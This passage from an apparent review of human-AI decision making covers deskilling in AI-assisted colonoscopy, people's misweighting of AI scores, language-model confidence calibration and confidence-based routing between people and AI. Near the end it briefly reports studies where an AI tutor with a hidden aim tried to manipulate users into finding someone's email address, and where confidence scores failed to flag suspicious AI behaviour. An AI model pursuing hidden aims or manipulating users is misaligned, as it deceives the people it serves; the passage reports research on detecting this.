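In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Some of this is reasonable, since a doubtful shadow is more likely to be harmless if few scans contain a tumour. The accuracy curve already reflects this caution when people see the score. But people may also stop looking sooner after a long run of empty images. Their accuracy at a given score then depends on the other images they have seen, so a curve estimated from a different mix could be wrong. The fact-checking experiment provides little evidence about this, because false statements were never rare in it.

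Selective automation can make targets more common or rarer among the cases people review. Suppose 6 of 1,000 mammograms show cancer, and the AI correctly clears 600 of the others. Radiologists then read the remaining 400, including all 6 with cancer. The cancer rate in the mammograms they read rises from 0.6% to 1.5%, and they may miss a smaller share of cancers because they see them more often.

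If the AI misses one cancer per 1,000 images it clears, a person auditing those images may look at hundreds without finding a cancer. If the auditor's attention then slips, the audit will undercount the AI's mistakes. A designer can add images with known cancers to the sample, which makes cancers less rare and shows how many the auditors miss.

### Can people lose skills by working with AI?

Months of work with an AI might also change how well people perform without it. Much of the debate concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and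 they switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared the three months before its introduction with three months after:

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 points after the AI was introduced, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If using the AI caused this, a comparison made only after its introduction would credit the AI with a gain of 2.9 points, even though doctors had found adenomas at least as often before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way. A designer who measures unaided accuracy only after staff have become used to seeing scores could make the same mistake.

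But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

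The fall was also largest at the centres with the highest detection rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates were partly due to luck. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before (0.063 against 0.062), so any extra misses were probably among less dangerous growths.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

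| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore be temporary.

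The Norwegian results don't rule out a substantial loss either. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval on the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so their detection rate could have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the inexperienced.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years in which they also used AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the same study doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of procedures without AI but in only 0.7% with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that these percentages represent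 only 31 and 16 cancers, that the cancers were large enough to see without AI, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study did not measure.

Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in the later work of doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

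People plausibly do worse without AI while they are getting used to having it, but there is little evidence of a lasting loss. In a published exchange of letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating. In the same exchange, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it is not necessarily harmful for doctors to practise a task less once an AI does it reliably, provided they can still cope when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. These are sensible precautions, but Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

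A loss of skill would also change the best hand-off thresholds. If fact-checkers became 3 points less accurate at every score, the range in which they beat the AI would shrink from 0.33–0.69 to about 0.37–0.63. Moving the thresholds to match would give fact-checkers fewer statements to practise on, which could lower their accuracy further. Keeping the old thresholds would give them some statements that the AI now judges better.

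### A field test

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI. But a doctor who loses skill in the first period may carry that loss into the second, so comparing two separate groups of doctors would give a clearer answer.

An employer could randomly assign staff to either full review with the score shown or selective automation for a year. Just before and just after that year, both groups would judge a random sample of cases from the whole range of AI assessments, some with the score shown and some with it hidden. Changes in season, workload or the mix of patients would affect both groups, so comparing their changes in accuracy would isolate the effect of the policy. Explaining the policy to only half of the selective-automation group would show how much of the effect depends on people knowing which cases the AI has removed.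 The employer could then switch the AI off for a few weeks and test everyone again to see whether any loss of skill lasts.

Suppose the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the two groups' changes, at scores where people are right about 63% of the time. Each group then needs, both before and after,

n ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.63 × 0.37 / 0.03² ≈ 8,100 judgements.

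The 4 appears because the comparison involves four measured averages, each with its own chance error. Comparing each person with their earlier self cancels out lasting differences between people. If those differences are the only reason each person's judgements cluster, about 81 people per group would be enough, each judging 100 such cases before the change and 100 after it.

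## Why people trust confident predictions too much or too little

A field test can show that staff do worse than the AI on cases where it is confident, but not why. Staff may give the AI's score too little weight, or their own evidence too much. They may double-count evidence the AI has already used, or stop looking for evidence once they see a confident score. Letting the AI decide those cases avoids the loss of accuracy whatever the cause, but an employer who has to leave the decision with people needs to know which mistake they are making.

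### Two mistakes that look the same

Agarwal and colleagues describe departures from the rule of adding log-odds by putting a weight on each source, in a model that goes back to work by the economist Grether in 1980. If true and false statements are equally common, the model is

log-odds of the answer = b × log-odds of the AI's score + c × log-odds of the person's own evidence.

When the AI's prediction and the person's own evidence are independent, the person should give each a weight of 1. If b, the weight on the AI's prediction, is below 1, the person relies on the AI too little. If c, the weight on their own evidence, is above 1, they are overconfident in that evidence.

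Suppose the score is 0.9, and the person's own evidence, taken alone, gives the statement a probability of 0.2. The log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39. Their sum, 0.81, is positive, so the person should answer "true".

| | b | c | Final probability | Score needed to outweigh the person's 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Neglect of the AI | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Overconfidence | 1 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

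Both mistakes lead to the answer "false". Two people with these weights would give the same answer on every statement, because doubling both weights doubles the total without changing its sign. Their accuracy curves are identical, so a designer can't tell from V(x) which mistake people are making.

People's stated probabilities can show whether they neglect the AI or are overconfident in their own judgment. If the AI's score is 0.5, which favours neither answer, and a person's own evidence supports a probability of 0.2, someone who neglects the AI reports 0.2, which is correct. An overconfident person who doubles the log-odds reports about 0.06, because doubling the log-odds squares the odds, from 1/4 to 1/16. The overconfident person would probably also overrule a colleague or a lab test too quickly, whereas someone who neglects only the AI might weigh other sources well.

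### How the fact-checking study separated them

Estimating the two weights requires knowing how strong people's own evidence is. When participants in the fact-checking experiment could not see the score, the probabilities they reported could differ only because of their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated those reports and estimated how often people find evidence of each strength, depending on the truth, the AI assessment and their effort.

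The researchers then matched ranks to work out how people combine their own evidence with the score they see. Suppose that, among statements with a score of 0.8, people's own evidence is 0.3 or lower in a fifth of cases, and a fifth of the reports made with the score visible are 0.44 or lower. If people with higher evidence always give higher reports, someone whose own evidence is 0.3 and who sees a score of 0.8 must report 0.44. The researchers repeated this for other scores and strengths of evidence, and compared the resulting rule with the best possible one.

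People reacted far too strongly to their own evidence and slightly too weakly to the AI. Perfect weighting would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting their underreaction to the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

The cruder weights given earlier, 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on people's own evidence, may explain why the corrections differ so much. Only the ratio of the AI's weight to the other weight affects a yes-or-no answer, and it is 0.5 when it should be 1. Raising the AI's weight to 1 increases the ratio only to about 0.63, while lowering the weight on people's own evidence to 1 increases it to 0.8.

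This also means a remedy can work without addressing the cause. If the fact-checkers doubled the weight they give the AI, to 1.6, they would reach the right yes-or-no answers while staying just as overconfident. Their stated probabilities would be too extreme, which matters if anyone else uses those probabilities.

The split relies on the strong assumptions that one number can summarise a person's evidence, that everyone combines it with the score in the same way, and that the three measures of effort capture any effect of the score on the evidence people find. The researchers also did not preregister this analysis. However, participants' stated probabilities were too extreme, especially when they had not used an outside source, and this simpler observation supports the researchers' conclusion.

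### Radiologists and the AI they neglected

Professional radiologists made a different mistake. In the radiology experiment that Agarwal and colleagues compare with the fact-checking one, radiologists put a weight of 0.26 on the AI and 0.87 on their own evidence. With these weights, the AI would need a score of 0.99 to outweigh a radiologist's evidence of 0.2.

In the radiology study, as described in its November 2025 revision, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

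Most participants (159) read different patients under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. A third group of 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI's score.

The AI ranked patients with a condition above patients without it more reliably than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing the AI's score moved radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history moved their estimates 4% closer to the experts' verdict on average.

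The AI's average effect combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI's score when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, or when they had been unsure without the score. They did worse with it when the AI was uncertain, or when they had already been confident that the condition was absent.

Neglecting the AI can't alone explain those losses, so the radiologists must have been making another mistake as well. A person who gives the score too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever the score changes that person's decision, a perfect reasoner would have made the same change. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is neglecting the AI can never do worse, on average, with its score than without it.

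The fact-checking study suggests that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The radiologists' opinions don't fit this very well, since only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. The two experiments also used different tasks, AIs and estimation methods, any of which could explain the difference.

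### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists and the AI looked at the same X-rays. Even among patients with the same correct diagnosis, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities to the patients the AI scored higher, so the two were relying on some of the same information. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's score too little weight and also treated it as independent of what they had seen in the X-rays.

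A radiologist can trust an AI's scores too much for some patients and too little for others. If they have already noticed the shadow that produced a high score, the score should not change their estimate, so even a weight of 0.26 is too high. For other patients, the same weight is far too low.

Counting the same evidence twice can greatly change a stated probability. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same feature of the same image, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who ignores the overlap might start treatment for a disease the patient probably doesn't have.

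Two models from 2026 show when AI advice does harm because people double count evidence they share with the AI. Both represent evidence as a pool of clues and define the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. In the February model, by Amin and colleagues, people estimate a quantity and treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. If λ is below one half, the AI always improves their estimates. If λ is above one half, a weak AI makes them worse, because it adds too little new evidence to make up for the double counting.

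Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend this to yes-or-no decisions and add a weight β on the AI, which should be 1 when there is no overlap. Let τ measure how much evidence each party has. Someone acting alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person who ignores the overlap does worse with the AI than without it when

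τ of the AI < τ of the person × (β + 2λ − 2)/β.

The right-hand side is positive only if the overlap λ is above 1 − β/2. The AI can therefore do harm only if the overlap exceeds one half at full weight (β = 1), or three quarters at half weight (β = 1/2).

The next table applies the model to a person who is right 76% of the time alone and ignores the overlap:

| AI alone | Overlap | Person with AI, full weight | Person with AI, half weight | Best choice |
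|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.1% | 90% | 75.3% | 75.9% | person alone |
| 76.0% | 50% | 79.3% | 78.9% | person with AI |
| 84.1% | 50% | 82.9% | 81.4% | AI alone |

With the weakest AI, some undertrust helps the person because it reduces the harm from double counting, but with the two better AIs, undertrust lowers accuracy. In the last row, the AI has all of the person's evidence plus an equal amount of other evidence, so the person has nothing to add.

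In the middle row, double counting makes the stated probability too extreme but doesn't change any yes-or-no answer. The person and the AI have equal amounts of evidence, so a perfect reasoner would reduce both weights by the same proportion.

Improving the AI can also make the person less accurate. When the overlap is 90% and the person gives the AI full weight, raising the AI's accuracy from 59% to 65% lowers the person's from 75.4% to 75.1%. In this model, though, someone who gives the AI full weight never loses more than about 1.4 points compared with working alone. If staff lose much more than that when they start using an AI, double counting of this kind is unlikely to be the main reason.

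In both models, if there is some overlap and people keep using the AI in the same way as it improves, the AI alone eventually beats the assisted person. At 50% overlap, this happens once the AI has about 1.6 times as much evidence as the person if the person gives the AI full weight, or 1.4 times if they give it half weight.

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's response. The 315 people in their sample got 61% of the questions right alone and 82% after seeing the response. People who used GPT-4o scored 85.1%, lower than the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. People who used Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, scored 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% it scored alone.

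The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, too little for double counting to do much harm. It ranged from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning. Undertrust did more harm, since people gave the AI only 0.285 of the weight it should have had. That figure may overstate their mistake, though. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's confidence by how often it got a question right over up to 50 attempts, and the participants never saw that number. They may have given the AI a low weight because they couldn't tell when it was reliable.

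### Less effort and less attention

Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5. Some of this gap may arise because statements on which the AI is certain are easier for people too. Agarwal and colleagues also compared visible with hidden scores within the same range of AI assessments, which removes that problem:

| Effect of showing the score | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
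|---|---|---|---|
| Time per statement | −4.4 seconds | −1.0 seconds | −7.0 seconds |
| Use of outside sources | −7.4 points | −2.9 points | −10.6 points |
| Accuracy from people's own evidence alone | −2.7 points | +0.2 points | −0.3 points |

Over all statements, the accuracy people could have reached from their own evidence alone fell by only 0.1 points. The drop was noticeable only for the lowest scores, where it was about twice its standard error. The researchers suggest that low scores affected people's beliefs more because they were rare. When scores were above 0.75, people cut their effort the most, but their evidence was hardly worse, so reduced effort can't explain much of why they did worse than the AI there. They may mostly have skipped searches that would have told them nothing useful.

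People can also keep making an effort but focus on the wrong information. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, studies radiologists who could see both the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. Without the AI, the history improved their assessments most when it was most informative. When they also saw the AI's predictions, their assessments moved furthest from a fully informed benchmark in those same cases.

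A radiologist who knows more about the image needs the patient's history less, so some loss of interest in it is reasonable. But the drop in the history's value was about 2.6 times what this would justify. The radiologists stayed active but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. This is a serious problem for full review, because private information like the history is a main reason for having a person decide.

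### When people follow a wrong AI

The same radiologists can trust an AI too little on average and too much on particular patients. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes such overtrust, in which the AI's prediction displaced information that should have changed the assessment. The raters in Google DeepMind's fact-verification study made a similar mistake when they followed wrong verdicts that came with persuasive reasoning.

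In July 2026, Diagnostic Imaging described a study in which Taib and colleagues measured where radiologists looked while using AI suggestions. Only false suggestions changed how they searched the image. When the AI raised a false alarm, radiologists spent less time looking but still correctly cleared most healthy patients. The greater danger was an AI that missed a finding. A hospital that tests its staff only with false alarms could therefore conclude that they are sceptical enough and overlook this danger.

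Miscalibrated scores can lead people to trust an AI too much even if they combine its score with their own evidence correctly. Suppose only 75% of the statements an AI scores at 0.95 are true, and a person's own evidence puts the probability at 0.2. If the person takes the AI's score at face value, they arrive at 0.83 and answer "true", but the correct probability is 0.43. Someone with the radiologists' weights would answer "false", the more likely answer, because giving the AI too little weight happens to offset its overconfidence. People who have used overconfident software may have learned to discount its scores, and would trust a calibrated AI too little if they kept doing so.

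### What agreement rates can't show

Companies often track how often staff accept the AI's answer. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 statements with a score of 0.8, of which 80 are true, and each overrules the AI 16 times:

| | False statements overruled | True statements overruled | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 14 | 2 | 92 |
| Reviewer B | 3 | 13 | 70 |

Reviewers A and B both agree with the AI 84% of the time. Reviewer A uses private information well, but Reviewer B would do better to copy the AI. No single agreement rate is right for everyone, because a person who knows nothing the AI doesn't should always agree with it.

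Comparing V(x) with the AI's accuracy would show that Reviewer B is misweighing something, but not what. Guo and colleagues' measure is more informative, and Kong and colleagues link the errors to their causes. They link siding with the AI too often or too rarely to the weight a person gives the AI, and siding with it on the wrong cases to double counting.

To estimate the weights themselves, a designer needs four things for each case: the person's probability without the score, the score, the final probability and the right answer. Two regressions then give the weights people use and the weights they should use:

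- Regress the log-odds of the final probability on the log-odds of the score and of the person's first probability.
- Run a logistic regression of the right answer on the same two log-odds.

If the first regression gives a weight of 0.3 to the AI and 0.9 to the person's own judgment, and the second gives 0.8 and 0.9, people neglect the AI. If the first instead gives 0.8 and 1.8, they are overconfident in their own judgment. This comparison does not assume that the person and the AI are independent, because any overlap between them lowers the weights in the second regression. A third regression estimates the overlap by predicting the person's first log-odds from the AI's, separately for true and false cases.

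Asking for a first answer may change the final one, because people don't like to contradict themselves. To address this, the radiology study left at least two weeks between readings for some participants, and the fact-checking study compared different statements.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Cause | Possible remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Teach people how often their own judgements are right | Feedback after every statement did not cure the fact-checkers |
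| Neglect of the AI | Teach people when to follow it | Mixed results in a simulation |
| Double counting | Train the AI to supply what people miss | Proposed in both 2026 models, but neither tests it |
| Less effort | Hide the score | More effort but lower accuracy in fact-checking |
| Following a wrong AI | Show probabilities, explain the system, hold people accountable | Weak or negative results for some versions |

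In a simulation using the ChatBench data, Kong and colleagues took the questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's and replaced the person's final choice with whichever answer a statistical model rated more likely to be correct. With GPT-4o, the statistical model chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, while people had done so in 70%. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to nearly that of GPT-4o alone. With Llama, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, probably because people could read the AI's answer and spot bad reasoning, while the statistical model used only two numbers. Telling staff to trust the AI more is therefore worth testing with a strong AI but risky with a weak one.

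The radiologists gave the AI too little weight even though, before starting, they had read about its accuracy and seen its output for 50 example patients. Agarwal and colleagues also offered a randomly chosen group of them a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Training people with feedback on their own cases might still teach them the correct weights, and the fact-checking study lists such training as a subject for future research.

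A researcher on a mammography study told RSNA in 2023 that showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable could help reduce overtrust. Google DeepMind's raters still followed wrong verdicts when they were shown the AI's confidence and paid a bonus for accuracy. Amin and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. Asking people to answer first also has a drawback. The ChatBench participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the AI, and they gave it too little weight.

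Coarse scores and selective automation can raise accuracy without changing how people think. In radiology, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's score with their own judgment correctly, many more patients should go to a radiologist who can see the score. An employer who finds effective training should therefore re-estimate the accuracy curve and reset the thresholds.

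## How the AI's calibration and accuracy move the thresholds

Hand-off thresholds depend on how accurate people are compared with a particular AI, so a designer who replaces or updates the AI has to check them again. In the fact-checking experiment, where the AI was GPT-4o, people should decide statements with scores from 0.33 to 0.69. Suppose a new AI gives a raw score of 0.8 to 100 statements, of which 55 are true. Without recalibration, the score is above the range for people, so the AI labels all the statements true and gets 55 right. Recalibration changes the score to 0.55, so the statements go to people, who get about 63 right.

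Past cases with known answers are enough to fix that mistake, but not to fix a score that is calibrated but hardly differs between the AI's right and wrong answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two AIs judge the same 200 statements, of which 140 are true. The first gives every statement a score of 0.7. The second gives 0.9 to 100 statements, of which 90 are true, and 0.5 to the other 100, of which 50 are true. Both AIs are calibrated, and each gets 140 right if the designer adopts its more likely answer.

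In the earlier worked example, people were right 62% of the time at a score of 0.5 and 72% at 0.7. If the same people work with the first AI, all 200 statements fall on the same side of any threshold, so the designer's best option is to give them all to people, who get 144 right. With the second AI, the AI keeps the 0.9 group and gets 90 right, while people get 62 of the other 100 right, for a total of 152.

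The second AI has better discrimination, meaning that its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the first AI, the same as chance, and about 0.74 for the second.

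Recalibration usually moves confidence scores up or down without changing their order, so it does little to help them separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried four recalibration methods on a confidence measure with an AUROC of 0.80, and none changed the AUROC by more than 0.01.

Good calibration on a mixture of tasks can also hide bad calibration on each one. If an AI is 80% confident on 100 medical questions and 100 legal ones, and gets 95 of the medical and 65 of the legal questions right, it is calibrated overall. A threshold of 75% would automate both groups, although the legal questions may need a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that rescaling improved calibration over the pooled datasets, but the average gap between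 confidence and accuracy within a dataset was still 14 to 18 points.

### Getting a confidence score from a language model

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The GPT-4o scores in the fact-checking experiment came from these token probabilities. Models that reason at length before answering don't readily provide these probabilities for the final answer, so a designer has to ask the model to state a probability, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

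The choice between token probabilities and the probabilities a model states can matter a lot. On a random sample of 5,000 statements, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone was right on 73.3% using token probabilities and 67.5% using stated ones. Answering "true" every time would have scored about 66%. Stated probabilities often appear to be rounded, which removes differences between statements. With the same model and human accuracy curve, switching from token to stated probabilities also lowered the predicted accuracy of selective automation from 75.7% to 70.7%.

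*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

Measuring confidence by the agreement between repeated answers needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes more computation and can be coarse. Five answers to a yes-or-no question can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives three levels of confidence. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also get the highest level.

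Xu and colleagues compared these signals on 191 questions that GPT-5-mini had answered 20 times each. Agreement and closely related measures had AUROCs of about 0.69 to 0.73. Stated confidence, averaged over the answers that matched the majority, did better at 0.79. But stated confidence did badly for GPT-4o on fact-checking, so a designer should test several measures on labelled cases of the kind the system will handle.

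### How good is the confidence of recent models?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

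Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, behind Google's older 2.5 models. A designer therefore can't assume that a newer model's confidence is more reliable.

The Brier score reflects accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.827 × 0.173 ≈ 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. That was probably easier here than in most jobs, because a quarter of the questions were designed to be unanswerable, such as one asking the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

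The difficulty of a case affects calibration too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If a designer recalibrates on a mixture of easy and hard cases, the AI may still be overconfident on the hard ones, in which case the designer will automate too many of them.

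Even on research problems, an AI's stated confidence can help distinguish the ones it will solve from the ones it won't. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its stated chances of success had an AUROC of 0.714.

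### When calibration drifts

An AI that was calibrated at launch can lose its calibration when the cases change. Suppose the share of true statements drops from 65.4% to 50%, while the evidence in the AI's scores stays equally strong. The odds implied by each score should then be divided by (0.654/0.346)/(0.5/0.5) ≈ 1.89. A statement scored 0.75 would be true only 61% of the time.

If people see the corrected scores and their accuracy curve hasn't changed, the right thresholds are still 0.33 and 0.69 on the corrected scale. On the old scale, they are now about 0.48 and 0.81. A designer who kept 0.33 and 0.69 on the old scale would automate statements scored 0.75, which people judge better, and send people statements scored 0.4, which the AI judges better.

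Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate as the data slowly shift. Recalibrating requires a steady supply of cases with known answers across the whole range of scores, which random audits of the automated cases can help provide. A new version of the model can change the scores suddenly, so the designer should recalibrate it before it decides any cases. There is little published evidence on how quickly language models' calibration drifts in use, so it is hard to say how often to check it.

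### Routing by confidence on harder tasks

In a study published in May 2026, Xu and colleagues tested whether confidence could be used to divide work between people and an AI. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested expert knowledge, some required finding facts or reading long texts, and some asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three people from Prolific answered it without help.

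The researchers dropped one source because the AI was right on 98.3% of its questions. They used 40% of the remaining questions to recalibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and the other 952 to test the result:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority of people | 49.9% |
| AI | 68.9% |
| AI or people, depending on confidence | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. The study was far too small to tell a gain of that size from chance.

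People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was little help in finding those questions, because it was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the three sets of questions about suspicious behaviour, every confidence measure had an AUROC of about 0.5.

People also did no better than the AI on the questions where it had low confidence. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident relative to others from the same source, it was right on 37.7% and the majority answer from people was right on 35.2%. These questions were hard for both people and the AI. In fact-checking, however, people were 12 percentage points more accurate than the AI at a score of 0.5. That advantage is why the second AI in the example with 200 statements was so useful, even though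 its AUROC was only 0.74.

Xu and colleagues found that, in conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden aim, people caught attempts to manipulate the user into finding someone's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links. Learning to defer, another kind of routing, is designed to find such patterns and might be able to use them, but there are too few examples to show how well it would work here.

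One possible reason for the small gain is that people could seldom correct the AI. Shi and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, followed up in October with 3,957 items on which people were more competitive with the AI. The human majority was right on 62.5% of items and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so perfect routing would have scored 78.0%.

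Routing still added nothing on average. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, recalibration method, and human and AI judges. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better judge alone. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73. There was plenty to gain from routing, but the confidence scores didn't identify the cases where it would help.

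The raters in both studies were not specialists, and doctors or accountants might do much better on the cases that are hard for their AI. But a designer should measure that advantage before building a system that relies on it.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

The thresholds described so far maximise accuracy. An organisation may instead want to limit errors, for example by ensuring that at most 5% of automated answers are wrong. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows how to choose a threshold that meets such a limit.

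In the system they study, one AI model writes an answer and a second, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer, up to ten times in their main test. The designer chooses the passing score and the number of rounds allowed. If no answer passes within those rounds, the task goes to an expert.

Before launch, the system runs on pilot tasks with a randomly chosen passing score. Whenever an answer passes, an expert marks it right or wrong by the standards they apply to their own work. The designer then tests each candidate rule. If experts found B errors among the R answers that a rule would have released, the test asks how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%:

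p = Pr(Binomial(R, 0.05) ≤ B).

If only one rule were tested, with a 10% risk of wrongly approving it, 45 answers without an error would be enough, because a rule with a 5% error rate would do that well only about 9.9% of the time (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.099). But three passing scores and ten round limits make 30 rules, and testing them all raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. With Cho and Sun's correction for this, a rule that allows all ten rounds is guaranteed approval after 88 answers without an error, or 128 with one error.

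The method picks the approved rule that automates the most answers. With at least 90% probability, the error rate among those answers is no higher than 5%. The guarantee covers the average over all automated answers, so a particular kind of question could still have a much higher error rate. It also assumes that neither the AI nor the mix of tasks changes after calibration.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, using corrected benchmark answers in place of the experts' judgements. As the number of judgements rose from 1,000 to 5,000, average automation rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the automated answers were wrong.

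Each of those two figures is an average over 30 repetitions with the same AI. In each repetition, the method either approved a rule that automated 25% of the test questions or automated nothing. It approved that rule 3 times with 1,000 judgements and 29 times with 5,000. If checking an answer takes an expert as long as doing the task, the rule makes up the time spent on 5,000 judgements only after 20,000 tasks, a quarter of which it automates.

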